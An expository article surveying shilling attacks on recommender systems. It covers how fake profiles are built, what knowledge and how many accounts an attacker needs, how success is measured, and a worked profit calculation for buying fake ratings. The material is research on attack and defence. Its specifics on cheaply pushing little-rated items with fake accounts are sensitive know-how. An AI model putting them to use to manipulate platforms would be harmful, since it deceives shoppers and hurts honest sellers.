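# What Attackers on Recommender Systems Need: Knowledge of the Model, Access to Ratings and Fake Feedback

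## What counts as an attacker's resource, and how is success measured?

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user of a shop or streaming service from a catalogue too large to browse. Most such systems use people's ratings, purchases and clicks to predict what each person will probably like next. Anyone who can open an account can add to this data, and a seller with a product to promote has a reason to add false data.

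In a shilling attack, the attacker registers fake users who leave made-up ratings or clicks so that the recommender shows one item, the target item, to more people. Papers also call this data poisoning, profile injection or an injective attack. A visual attack alters the product photograph instead. Some recommenders take an item's look into account, and sellers often supply the pictures, so a slightly altered picture can raise the item's rank. An attacker's success presumably depends on what they know and how much fake data they can inject. Measuring how strongly it depends on these resources requires defining both the resources and the attack's effect in terms that can be quantified.

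### How collaborative filtering scores an item

Collaborative filtering, the family of methods that shilling attacks aim at, predicts a person's taste from the past behaviour of many users and needs no description of the items. The classic version works with neighbours. To predict how Alice will rate a book, a user-based system finds the users whose past ratings most resemble hers and averages their opinions of the book, with more weight for the closest matches. The formula that Lam and Riedl used in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004) is typical:

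$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $p_{u,i}$ is the predicted rating of user $u$ for item $i$, $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating, and the sum runs over the $k$ most similar users who have rated the item (often $k=20$). The weight $w_{u,v}$ is the Pearson correlation between two users' ratings, which ranges from −1 for opposite tastes to +1 for matching ones. Subtracting each neighbour's average $\bar r_v$ corrects for some people rating more generously than others.

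An item-based system turns the table on its side. It looks for items that tend to get similar ratings from the same people, and then extrapolates from the user's own ratings of those items:

$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j} s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j} |s_{i,j}|}$$

The similarity $s_{i,j}$ between two items is usually an adjusted cosine. For every user who rated both items, the system subtracts that user's average from each of the two ratings. The similarity is high when the two differences tend to have the same sign and size. In a user-based system, a fake user can become Alice's neighbour and directly influence what she sees. An item-based system instead uses Alice's own ratings, which an attacker can't change, so the attacker can only try to change which items count as similar to the target.

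The third method, matrix factorisation, compresses the whole table of ratings into a model. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe every user and every item by a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, called factors. A film's factors might capture how serious it is or how much action it has, and a user's factors how much that person cares for each quality. The predicted rating is

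$$\hat r_{u,i} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{\top} p_u$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all ratings, $b_i$ and $b_u$ are the amounts by which this item and this user depart from it, and $q_i^{\top} p_u$ multiplies the two lists of factors entry by entry and adds up the products. In Koren and colleagues' example the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average, and Joe is a critical viewer who gives 0.3 less, so before any matching of tastes the estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. The system learns all these numbers by minimising the squared error on the ratings it already has, plus a penalty on large values. Fake ratings enter as extra terms in that sum. A batch of invented five-star ratings pulls up the target's $b_i$, and the other items that the fake users rate influence the kind of taste towards which the target's factors drift. Koren and colleagues themselves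 note that a system may face adversarial users, and that it can give each rating a confidence weight so that doubtful ones count for less.

### Push, nuke and the make-up of a fake profile

A push attack tries to raise the target item, while a nuke attack tries to keep it off people's lists. Attackers usually push an item to sell their own product and nuke one to hurt a competitor's. Most of the research is on push attacks.

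A fake profile is the set of ratings or clicks from one fake account. It has up to four parts. The target item gets the highest possible rating in a push and the lowest in a nuke. The attacker chooses selected items because many users have rated them or because the people the attacker wants to reach like them. Filler items, usually drawn at random from the catalogue, get ratings that make the profile resemble an ordinary user's. The remaining items are unrated. Profile size is the number of rated items.

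Target ratings alone would do little against a neighbourhood method. Users with no rated items in common have no correlation, so a profile that contains only the target never becomes anybody's neighbour. The filler and selected items make the fake user similar to genuine ones. Most of the named attack types in the older literature differ only in how they choose and rate these items. For example, the segment attack pairs the target with a few films that one group of fans loves.

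### Alice, Eve and three fake profiles

A small example from 2005 shows the mechanism. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, imagine a bookshop with a five-point rating scale, a customer called Alice, seven other genuine users, and an author called Eve who wants to sell the book labelled Item6. Alice has rated four books and has not seen Item6. Eve adds three fake profiles, each of which gives Item6 a 5. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, print the ratings behind the example. The profiles that correlate positively with Alice look like this:

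| Profile | Correlation with Alice | Rating of Item6 | Profile's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| User6 | 0.94 | 2 | 3.0 |
| User2 | 0.76 | 2 | 2.0 |
| User3 | 0.72 | 1 | 2.2 |
| User4 | 0.21 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Attack1 | 1.00 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Attack3 | 0.93 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Attack2 | 0.89 | 5 | 3.4 |

Before the attack, the user most similar to Alice is User6, who gave the book a 2, so a system that copies the nearest neighbour's rating predicts a 2 and does not recommend the book. After the attack, her nearest neighbour is Attack1, and the system predicts a 5.

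The jump is this simple because the example uses one neighbour and copies that neighbour's rating. With the full user-based formula and every positively correlated profile as a neighbour, Alice's prediction rises from about 2.5 to about 3.7. That is still a large change for three accounts, but the shop has only eight genuine customers.

Attack1's perfect correlation is also weaker than it looks. Judging by the printed figures, the profile shares only two rated books with Alice, and two points always give a correlation of exactly +1 or −1 (unless one user rated both books the same). Lam and Riedl note that practical systems guard against this by scaling down correlations based on few shared items. The version they tested multiplies the correlation by $n/50$ for $n$ shared items, which would cut Attack1's weight from 1.00 to 0.04. To avoid this penalty, they had their fake users rate every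 film in the catalogue.

Eve's profiles also work on an item-based system, but for a different reason. She knows that Item1 is popular in Alice's group of readers, and all three profiles give a 5 to both Item1 and Item6. Calculated from the printed ratings, the adjusted cosine between the two books is negative before the attack and positive after it. Once the system treats the books as similar, the 5 that Alice gave Item1 counts in favor of recommending Item6 to her.

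### Knowledge and capacity

Eve needed some knowledge of her readers' tastes and three accounts. Mobasher and colleagues count these needs as two kinds of cost. Knowledge cost is the effort of gathering information about the system or its users, and it grows with the detail an attack requires. Execution cost is the effort of entering the profiles and ratings. They include it even though software can automate the work, because a site can limit how fast anyone builds up profiles. An attack with a few short profiles is therefore more practical, and it is also harder to detect. A year earlier, Lam and Riedl had listed similar costs, including the difficulty of interacting with the site. For example, a CAPTCHA at registration can make the same attack take far more effort.

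More recent work tends to treat the same two things as a budget. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) divides an attacker's resources into knowledge and capacity. Knowledge can mean knowing what type of model the site runs, seeing the model's parameter values, or having read access to the ratings it learns from. Capacity is the number of fake users and the amount of fake feedback the attacker can inject. One hundred accounts are the same capacity on any site, but the effort or money needed to create them depends on what the site requires for registration. Laboratory studies nearly always fix the budget without accounting for that effort or money.

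Cohen and colleagues' list of things to know mixes two kinds of knowledge that an attacker can have separately. One is data knowledge, which concerns the ratings. Attacks need different amounts of it, which can be counted for the test set that Mobasher and colleagues used. That set has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. The crudest attack needs one number, the average of all ratings. A better informed attack needs the average for each film the attacker rates, up to 1,682 numbers. Copying real users' profiles requires the rating table.

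Model knowledge is what the attacker knows about the recommender's algorithm, parameters and outputs. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) makes the usual distinction between white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the type of model and its parameters, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows neither. A black-box attacker can either plan the attack on a surrogate model they have trained, hoping it transfers to the real system, or query the real system and learn from its outputs.

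A black-box attacker cannot see the model but may still have some or all of the ratings. In the threat model of *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), the attacker never sees the model, and the share of the training data they can read varies, up to all of it. *IndirectAD* (2025) also assumes an unknown model but gives the attacker only part of the data, citing the partial datasets that companies such as Amazon and Steam have made public. Two black-box results can thus come from attackers with very different access to data. Access to ratings can also make up for some of the missing knowledge of the model, because the attacker can train a surrogate model on them.

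Measures of an attacker's capacity should separate accounts from feedback events, because either can run short. Researchers usually report accounts as a fake-user share, the number of fake users divided by the number of genuine ones. For the 943-person film dataset, a 1% share means about ten accounts. Events are individual ratings or clicks, so their total is the number of accounts times the profile size. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) uses a typical current budget, with a fake-user share of 1% and each fake user limited to the number of items an average real user has interacted with. On the film dataset, that allows roughly a thousand fake ratings beside 100,000 genuine ones, so the attacker's share of events is also about 1%.

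An attack's share of accounts need not match its share of events (here, ratings). Lam and Riedl used a larger film dataset of 7,463 users, 3,404 films and just under a million ratings. Their smallest attack added 25 fake users, only 0.3% of users, but each rated every film, producing about 85,000 fake ratings, or 8.5% of the genuine total. This attack is a third the size of the 2026 standard when measured by accounts, but more than eight times as big when measured by events. Attack sizes from different decades therefore cannot be compared without also knowing the profile size.

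A small budget in a paper also doesn't prove that the attack would get past a real site's controls. *IndirectAD* acknowledges that, although a low fake-user share reduces the number of profiles the attacker has to run, its experiments do not test the attack against a platform's full set of anti-abuse mechanisms.

### Three ways to score an attack

The oldest common measure is prediction shift, the change in the predicted rating of the target item. For one user and one item it is the prediction after the attack minus the prediction before:

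$$\Delta_{u,i} = p'_{u,i} - p_{u,i}$$

The measure averages this over the users tested, and then over the target items if there are several. In the bookshop example, Alice's shift is 3 points in the simplified version and about 1.2 with the full formula. The measure is easy to compute and picks up small effects, but it only makes sense where the system predicts a rating. Many services have no ratings, so they learn from clicks or purchases and produce a ranking of items.

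Hit ratio counts places on lists instead. In Cohen and colleagues' version, $\mathcal S$ is the set of user–item pairs under attack, and $H^k_{u,i}$ is 1 if item $i$ is among the top $k$ recommendations for user $u$ and 0 if not:

$$HR@k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal S} H^{k}_{u,i}$$

With a single target item, the hit ratio (HR) is the share of measured users who see it. An HR@10 of 0.3 means the item is in the top ten for three in ten of those users. In a large catalogue, a randomly chosen item has almost no hits before the attack, so one can treat the hit ratio after the attack as its effect.

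Lam and Riedl wanted a measure of list places that deals with ties, since a system that predicts whole ratings for thousands of films will often have more equal scores than places left. Their expected top-N occupancy is the average number of target items on a user's list of length $N$, on the assumption that the system orders tied items at random. If $T$ is the set of target items and $U$ the set of users, one can write it as

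$$ExpTopN = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\;\sum_{t\in T} \Pr(t \text{ is in the top } N \text{ for } u)$$

In the paper's worked example, three items hold the first three places in a user's top-5 list outright. One of them is a target item, which contributes 1 to the occupancy. Three more items tie for the remaining two places. One of these is also a target, with a two-in-three chance of appearing, so it contributes about 0.67 and the user's occupancy is about 1.67. Unlike a hit ratio, occupancy can exceed 1 because it is summed over target items. The two measures are equal when there is one target and no ties.

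Prediction shift and list measures can give very different results for the same attack. Suppose an attack raises an unpopular film's predicted rating from 2.0 stars to 3.5. If the user has ten other films predicted at 4.5 or more, the film still won't make the top-10 list, despite the large shift. Another film predicted at 4.4 might need only a tenth of a star to get on the list. The average shift doesn't show whether the attacked films reached it.

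Cohen and colleagues saw an extreme form of the problem with two crude image attacks they included for comparison. One replaced the target's picture with the picture of the most popular item in its category, and the other blended a faint copy of that picture into the original. Both reliably raised the target's score and moved it up thousands of places on average, but the hit ratio stayed close to zero. Their clothing catalogue has 455,412 items, so an item can rise five thousand places and still have hundreds of thousands ahead of it.

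Prediction shift and top-40 occupancy can also disagree in the other direction. When Lam and Riedl added 100 fake users to an item-based system, those who rated films at random moved the targets' predictions by only 0.07 stars but raised their top-40 occupancy by 229%. Fake users who rated each film near its own average moved predictions by 0.47 stars but raised occupancy by 117%. The second attack therefore looks stronger by prediction shift, although it won fewer places. Occupancy is surely the better guide for a seller, who gains nothing from a higher score that no customer sees.

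Hit ratios from different papers are seldom comparable, because list lengths and catalogue sizes vary so much. Mobasher and colleagues used lists of 17 for part of their work, or 1% of their 1,682 films. Cohen and colleagues usually used lists of 20, about 0.004% of the clothing catalogue. Lam and Riedl chose 40 because the logs of their own film site showed that half of all recommendation searches ended within the first 40 items. Hit ratios also depend on which users are counted. If a horror film is recommended to most horror fans and nobody else, its hit ratio is high among the fans and low across the site, and the first figure is probably the relevant one for its producer.

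Measuring one item's place on a recommendation list is not enough when the attacker cares about the whole list. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues consider a seller who wants their own book on the list and rival titles off it. They propose assigning each possible outcome a value to the attacker, weighting it by its probability, and measuring the attack's success by the change in the total. The idea is sound, but it requires knowing what each outcome is worth to the attacker, whereas a top-k hit ratio requires only the lists.

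### The claim to test

Cohen and colleagues write that shilling attacks become more effective as the attacker's resources increase. They call it trivial that more knowledge and capacity bring more effect, and many papers take this for granted. They argue that visual attacks also show a trade-off between resources and effect, but that the resources involved are "entirely different".

The rule about shilling always holds for the best possible attack, because an attacker who receives extra accounts or information can leave them unused. Experiments, however, measure particular methods, which can waste extra accounts or use extra information badly. For these methods the rule is an empirical claim that could be true for one algorithm and false for another. The rule also doesn't specify how much an attack gains from extra resources. An attack that gains a lot from its first ten accounts and almost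 nothing from the next hundred satisfies it, as does one that gains steadily.

The claim about visual attacks is easier to test. To change a photograph, an attacker must be able to upload images, which no shilling attack requires. But if the attacker must also open accounts on the site or know what its users have bought, the two kinds of attack share some resources, and "entirely different" is too strong.

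## How does the effect grow with the number of fake users and ratings?

The simplest system to attack is a site that ranks items by their average rating. Suppose an item has $n$ genuine ratings with mean $\mu$, and an attacker adds $m$ fake ratings at the top of the scale, $r_{max}$. The genuine ratings sum to $n\mu$ and the fake ones to $m\,r_{max}$, so the new average is $(n\mu + m\,r_{max})/(n+m)$. Subtracting $\mu$ gives the shift:

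$$\Delta = \frac{m\,(r_{max}-\mu)}{n+m}$$

Here are the results on a five-point scale for two items that both average 3:

| Fake top ratings | Shift for an item with 100 genuine ratings | Shift for an item with 10 genuine ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

For the item with 100 genuine ratings, each of the first ten fakes adds about 0.018 stars, and each of the last 75 adds about 0.008. The shift can never reach 2 stars, the distance from 3 to 5, and it is 1 star when there are as many fake ratings as genuine ones. Only the ratio of $m$ to $n$ matters, so ten fakes shift an item with ten ratings as much as a hundred fakes shift an item with a hundred, and items with few ratings therefore take few fakes to move.

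The attacker usually wants a place on a list, though, and the sums for that look different. If the item needs an average of $c$ to get on the list, setting the new average equal to $c$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = n\,\frac{c-\mu}{r_{max}-c}$$

The item with 100 ratings needs 100 fakes to reach a cutoff of 4.0, and 300 to reach 4.5. With fewer fakes than the cutoff requires, its average rises but it gains no places in recommendation lists. In a personalised system the cutoff differs from user to user, so the item would enter users' lists gradually. As fake users are added, the hit ratio could therefore stay almost flat at first, then climb, then level off, even though each added fake user raises the predicted rating by less than the one before.

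### Lam and Riedl's bots

Real recommenders weight some raters more than others, so the formula is only a guide. Lam and Riedl made the classic measurements by adding 25, 50 or 100 fake users, which they called bots, to their large film dataset. A RandomBot rates films at random around 3.6, the average of all ratings on the site. An AverageBot rates each film at random around that film's own average. Both kinds rate every film, and in a push attack both give a 5 to all 22 target films.

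The table shows the push results. The last column is calculated from the occupancy before the attack, which was 0.57 target films per user's top-40 list in the user-based system and 0.24 in the item-based one.

| System | Bots | Prediction shift | Change in top-40 occupancy | Target films on an average list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | 25 RandomBots | 0.50 | +711% | 4.6 |
| User-based | 50 RandomBots | 0.67 | +1,190% | 7.4 |
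| User-based | 100 RandomBots | 0.83 | +1,649% | 10.0 |
| User-based | 25 AverageBots | 1.03 | +1,286% | 7.9 |
| User-based | 50 AverageBots | 1.19 | +1,674% | 10.1 |
| User-based | 100 AverageBots | 1.30 | +1,918% | 11.5 |
| Item-based | 25 RandomBots | 0.03 | +150% | 0.60 |
| Item-based | 50 RandomBots | 0.05 | +171% | 0.65 |
| Item-based | 100 RandomBots | 0.07 | +229% | 0.79 |
| Item-based | 25 AverageBots | 0.36 | +158% | 0.62 |
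| Item-based | 50 AverageBots | 0.43 | +154% | 0.61 |
| Item-based | 100 AverageBots | 0.47 | +117% | 0.52 |

The user-based system shows diminishing returns. The first 25 AverageBots put about 7.3 more target films on the average list, the next 25 added 2.2, and the last 50 added only 1.4. RandomBots have a smaller effect at first, but their returns diminish more slowly. The smallest attack used 25 bots, so these experiments would have missed any flat stretch at the start of the curve.

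Attackers who know each film's average rating can get the same effect with fewer fake accounts. Twenty-five AverageBots, which use this knowledge, produced a larger prediction shift than 100 RandomBots (1.03 against 0.83), so by that measure the knowledge seems to be worth more than a fourfold increase in accounts. The advantage is smaller for occupancy, the measure a seller cares about. The 100 RandomBots achieved higher occupancy than the 25 AverageBots (1,649% against 1,286%), and it takes about 50 AverageBots to match them, so the knowledge was worth roughly a doubling of accounts.

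In the item-based system, attacks with more bots sometimes did worse. Going from 25 to 100 AverageBots raised the prediction shift from 0.36 to 0.47, but the gain in occupancy fell from 158% to 117%. RandomBots that tried to nuke the target films made them appear more often, by 146% with 25 bots, 204% with 50 and 333% with 100. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, but in small examples they had seen an attack push an item for some users and nuke it for others, and they suspected something similar here. These results are a counterexample to the rule that Cohen and colleagues call trivial, at least for a fixed method of attack.

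A hundred bots are only 1.3% of the site's users, but at 3,404 ratings each they add about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as the site already had. Lam and Riedl did not try to limit the effort required or hide the bots, and they point out that an operator could easily spot users with so many ratings.

### Why the AverageBots level off early

A possible explanation is that the bots run out of neighbours to replace, since the user-based system uses only 20 for each prediction. AverageBots resemble most people a little, because most people's ratings tend to follow the films' averages. They have also rated every film that each user has rated, so they avoid the penalty for small overlaps. If they outrank the genuine raters, 25 of them are enough to fill all 20 places, and further bots can only replace other bots. This is an inference, as the paper doesn't report who the neighbours were.

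RandomBots would take longer to fill the neighbour places because their ratings correlate with a given user's only by chance, and the system ignores correlations below 0.1. For a user with 134 ratings, the average in this dataset, roughly one RandomBot in eight would pass that threshold. That would give about three neighbours from 25 bots and twelve from 100, which fits the effect levelling off more slowly.

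A test in the same paper limits how much this can explain. A reviewer suggested that the user-based system was so easy to attack because its neighbourhood was small, so Lam and Riedl repeated some experiments with 500 neighbours. The differences were very small, and the system was slightly easier to attack overall with the larger neighbourhood. Bots evidently don't need to crowd out the genuine raters. For the 18 of 22 target films that had fewer than 500 ratings, the larger neighbourhood had room for every sufficiently similar rater, genuine or fake. The prediction was a weighted average of all of them, which is close to what the dilution formula describes.

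### Larger attacks and shorter profiles

A research group at DePaul University tested a wider range of attack sizes on the smaller film dataset, which has 943 users. In *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams tested fake-user shares of up to 15% against a user-based system, averaging over 50 target films and 50 users. In the average attack, each fake user rates films near those films' average ratings. At a 5% share, or about 47 accounts, this attack raised predicted ratings by 1.7 stars, and the random attack raised them by slightly over 1.4. The average rating in this dataset is 3.6, so either increase is enough to take an ordinary film to or very near the top of the scale.

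Tripling the fake accounts from 5% to 15% can have added at most about a tenth of a star to the effect of the average attack, because the scale of the graph that goes up to 15% ends at 1.8 stars.

These attacks used short profiles. Williams tried different filler sizes, meaning the share of the catalogue that each fake user rates besides the target, and kept the most effective one for each attack. It was 3% (about 50 films) for the average attack and 6% (about 100) for the random attack. Genuine users in the dataset rated 106 films on average. With a 5% share of fake users, the average attack used about 2,400 ratings, or 2.4% of the dataset, and moved predictions further than any of Lam and Riedl's bots did with a far larger share of the ratings. The datasets and target films differ, so the two shifts aren't strictly comparable, but the fake users clearly didn't need to rate the whole catalogue.

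Lam and Riedl's bots needed long profiles to avoid the penalty for small overlaps, but the algorithm Williams describes has no such penalty. Without it, a short profile can even have an advantage, because two people who share only three or four films often have a correlation near +1 by chance, and the system picks the users with the highest correlations as neighbours. So the value of an extra filler rating probably depends on whether the algorithm has this penalty, which outsiders can't see.

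The DePaul papers are not quite consistent about profile size. Williams and colleagues write that the average attack works with few filler items but that a random attack usually has to rate every item to be effective, and Mobasher and colleagues also describe the random attack as rating everything. The 6% optimum contradicts this, and it is the better evidence, at least for user-based systems, because it comes from a direct comparison of sizes. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* also found, on much newer models, that longer profiles do not always help.

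Mobasher and colleagues raised the share of fake accounts to 15% and found that the average attack consistently moved predictions much less in an item-based system than in a user-based one. They also tested the bandwagon attack, which gives top ratings to the target and to a few bestsellers that many people have rated. With either attack, the hit ratio in the item-based system stayed below about 3%, even for lists of 50 films. An attacker could keep adding accounts without many customers seeing the target.

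The segment attack, whose profiles give the lowest rating to everything except the target and the fans' favourites, did better. Williams and colleagues used five horror films and measured the effect on people who had rated at least three of them highly. With a fake-user share of only 1%, the item-based prediction for these people rose by 0.6 stars, and it kept rising roughly logarithmically as the share grew. Each doubling of the accounts therefore adds about the same amount, so going from 10 accounts to 20 would gain as much as going from 70 to 140. The effect has no ceiling within the range tested, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as many additional accounts as the one before.

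They compared this with a recommender based on probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), which sorts users into overlapping groups and predicts from each group's profile. Its prediction shift was smaller for small attacks and stopped growing at a share of about 5%. A fake user in this system affects Alice only by changing the profile of a whole group, and genuine members dilute that change. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) found in a large set of simulations that certain attacks work very well on both user-based and item-based systems, but that hybrid recommenders, which combine ratings with other kinds of information, may be more robust.

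### Popular and obscure targets

The dilution formula predicts that popular items are hard to move. Lam and Riedl tested this with target films that had anywhere from no ratings to 2,654. When they added 100 AverageBots to the user-based system, the number of ratings a film already had explained most of the variation in how many top-40 places it gained ($r^2 = 0.874$), and films with few ratings gained most. But popularity did not predict the gain in the item-based system, and it was a poor predictor of the prediction shift in both systems. The shift correlated instead with the film's average rating ($r^2 = 0.853$ for the item-based system), the other quantity in the formula. How much a film's genuine raters disagreed made no difference.

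Sixteen of the 22 target films had fewer ratings than the dataset's average of 294, which made them easier targets. The nineteenfold increase in occupancy is therefore an average over mostly easy targets, and a seller with a well-known product should expect a smaller increase.

However, sellers most want to push new products, which begin with no ratings. One long-standing user of MovieLens, the film site that supplied the data, was convinced that people frequently shilled new films there, and this suspicion partly motivated the study. Lam and Riedl looked hard for shill ratings but found no evidence of them.

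*Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) studies an attacker who wants to reach one cluster of users with similar tastes. Shams and Leith refit one half of the model at a time. When they refit only the users' factors, nothing changes for genuine users, because their factors depend on their own ratings and on item factors that stay fixed. The attack can then work only by pulling the cluster's average towards the fake users, which has little effect if genuine users greatly outnumber them.

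When the system refits the items' factors, the attack has a much stronger effect. The target's new list of factors is

$$V = \Big(\sum_{i} U_i U_i^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i} U_i R_i$$

where the sums run over everyone who rated the target, $U_i$ is the factors of rater $i$, $R_i$ is the rating, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty on large values. A special case makes this easier to read. Suppose that all the raters, genuine and fake, have the same factors $u$. The fake users' filler ratings are meant to bring them close to this. The predicted rating for that cluster then becomes

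$$u^{\top}V = \frac{n\mu + m\,r_{max}}{n+m+\lambda/\lVert u\rVert^{2}}$$

This is the plain average again, except that the penalty acts like a few extra ratings of zero. In this case, adding fake ratings to matrix factorisation also has diminishing returns, and items with few ratings are again easier to attack.

The derivation also shows that only genuine ratings from the cluster under attack protect an item. The number of people in the cluster doesn't matter if they haven't rated the item. A comedy with 2,000 ratings, only 15 of them from horror fans, may be easy to push to horror fans but hard to push to the whole site. Shams and Leith conclude from their analysis and experiments on two real datasets that items with few ratings in the target cluster are particularly vulnerable. Their attacker needs to know only the cluster's average rating for each item.

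Newer models show the same tendency, with exceptions. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, injected 50 fake users, about 5% of the smaller film dataset. They attacked five random items and then five items with almost no ratings, which here meant one at most. NMF is a form of matrix factorisation, and the other three models use neural networks. These are the results for the ordinary average attack, measured over all users:

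| Model | Shift, random targets | Shift, little-rated targets | HR@10, random targets | HR@10, little-rated targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1.78 | 2.90 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| NNMF | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| U-AutoEncoder | 1.02 | 3.03 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| I-AutoEncoder | 1.10 | 1.38 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The dilution formula predicts large shifts here, because fifty top ratings far outweigh one genuine rating. The hit ratio usually rises as well, though hardly at all for the last model. On FilmTrust, a second dataset of film ratings, the prediction shift was again larger for little-rated targets on all four models, but the hit ratio fell on three of them and barely changed on the fourth, perhaps because obscure items start so far down the ranking. With only five targets in each group, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

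### Does the curve keep its shape on current models?

There is little evidence on how the effect grows with attack size. Lin and colleagues tested only one size, a 5% share, so their results can't show a trend. They do suggest that models more modern than neighbourhood methods are still easy to manipulate at that size. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* also tested only one size, a fixed 1% budget. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead makes an exploratory test of whether measures inspired by epidemics can rank recommender configurations by the expected outcome of an attack.

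Returns should diminish on any model that fits a rating scale, since the fake ratings compete with genuine ones in the same sum of errors and nobody can rate above the maximum. Many current systems instead learn from clicks, or from which items people view together, and produce scores with no fixed maximum, so the ceiling in the dilution formula does not apply to them. The hit ratio still cannot exceed 1, so the curve must flatten eventually, but it could do so at a very different share from the 5% seen in the older experiments. The curve for a current model might also start with a long flat stretch, where small attacks achieve almost nothing. Finding out would require testing attack sizes from a fraction of a percent up to about 10%.

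### When is another fake user worth paying for?

When returns diminish, an attacker who pays for ratings should stop at some point. In *Attacking Recommender Systems*, Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007) measured attack size by the number of ratings inserted and built a framework that compares the attacker's gains with the financial cost of the attack. They found that third parties can profit even after paying for the ratings.

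A simpler calculation with the dilution formula shows how such a trade-off works. Suppose each extra star of average rating is worth $V$ to the seller, and each fake top rating costs $c$, including the account behind it. The profit is

$$V\,\frac{m\,(r_{max}-\mu)}{n+m} - c\,m$$

It is largest when the last fake rating brings in exactly what it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$m^{*} = \sqrt{nK} - n, \qquad K = \frac{V\,(r_{max}-\mu)}{c}$$

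If $n$ is greater than $K$, the answer is negative and the seller should not attack. Suppose an extra star is worth \$1,000, a fake rating costs \$5, and items average 3 out of 5, so that $K$ is 400. For an item with 25 genuine ratings, the best attack uses 75 fakes, gains 1.5 stars and makes \$1,125. For an item with 100 genuine ratings, it uses 100 fakes, gains one star and makes \$500. Once an item has 400 genuine ratings, even the first fake costs more than it brings in. Popularity therefore protects an item by making an attack unprofitable well before it becomes impossible. Doubling the cost of a fake rating halves $K$, so an item needs half as many genuine ratings to be safe.

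The prices here are invented, and a seller profits from places on lists rather than from stars. Burke and colleagues' measure of payoff, the change in the attacker's expected utility, would measure the benefit better. Lam and Riedl's results can at least be converted into places on lists. Across their 7,463 users, each of the first 25 AverageBots won about 2,200 top-40 places for the target films, each of the next 25 won about 660, and each of the last 50 won about 210. If every bot costs the same, the last ones win about a tenth as many places for the money as the first.

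Whether extra accounts or extra ratings are harder to add depends on the site. Williams treats ratings as easier to add, because software can fill them in while a site can demand human effort at registration. On such a site, an attacker would do best with few accounts that each rate many items, up to the point where the long profiles weaken the attack or give it away. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) argue instead, in *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?*, that rating many items is expensive, because most services require people to buy an item before they can rate it.

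If each rating required a purchase, the 47-account average attack would need about 2,400 purchases. The random attack would need nearly twice as many because its profiles are longer, and it would have less effect. A hundred of Lam and Riedl's bots would each have to buy the entire catalogue.

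## What does access to the ratings add?

An attacker who cannot add more accounts can try to make better use of the ones they have. The site's existing ratings help by showing which items a fake user should rate and which scores will have the most effect. The named shilling attacks differ mainly in how much of this information they use.

### Averages and bestsellers

The random attack needs only the site-wide average, which an outsider can often work out by observation, as Mobasher and colleagues point out. The amount of data needed for the average attack depends on how much the fake profiles overlap. If 47 accounts all rate the same 50 films, the profile size that worked best for Williams, the attacker has to look up 50 averages. If each account rates its own random 50, together they cover about three-quarters of the 1,682 films, and the attacker needs almost 1,300 averages. Many shops print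 an item's average rating on its page, so the attacker mostly needs time to collect them.

Against Lam and Riedl's user-based system, knowing the item averages helped about as much as doubling the number of fake accounts, but it can be useless against other systems. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests six standard attacks on NMF and a neural version of it, using Amazon ratings of books, car products and pet supplies and a fake-user share of 5%. The average attack moved predictions less than the random attack in all six combinations of model and dataset, and it had a lower hit ratio in five. For books with NMF, the target reached the top ten of 10.0% of users after the random attack and 6.9% after the average attack. Item averages help fake users become neighbours of genuine ones. Matrix factorisation doesn't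 look for neighbours, so the advantage could easily disappear there, although this doesn't explain why the average attack did worse.

The bandwagon attack, which pairs the target with bestsellers, uses common knowledge instead of site data. A few bestsellers collect so many of the ratings that almost any genuine user will have rated some of the same items as the fake users. Mobasher and colleagues found that this attack worked about as well as the average attack on a user-based system and slightly worse on an item-based one. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, it had a lower hit ratio than the random attack in all six combinations. This may be because a top rating for a bestseller also helps the bestseller, which competes with the target for places in the recommendations.

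O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre had shown earlier that knowing certain statistics about a domain is enough for a successful attack. In *Recommender Systems* (2005), they found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker had little of this knowledge. The results for the random attack are consistent with this. Item-based systems are the exception, because attacking them requires a particular kind of knowledge rather than more knowledge.

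### The favourites of one group

An attacker on an item-based system wants the target to resemble things that Alice already likes. An attacker who knew her favourites could give top ratings to them and to the target. Mobasher and colleagues call this the favourite-item attack and treat it as an upper bound on what such knowledge can achieve, because it would require a separate attack for every user and a list of what each one likes. Their segment attack uses the favourites of a group instead. An author promoting a children's fantasy book, for example, would give top ratings to both the book and the Harry Potter series.

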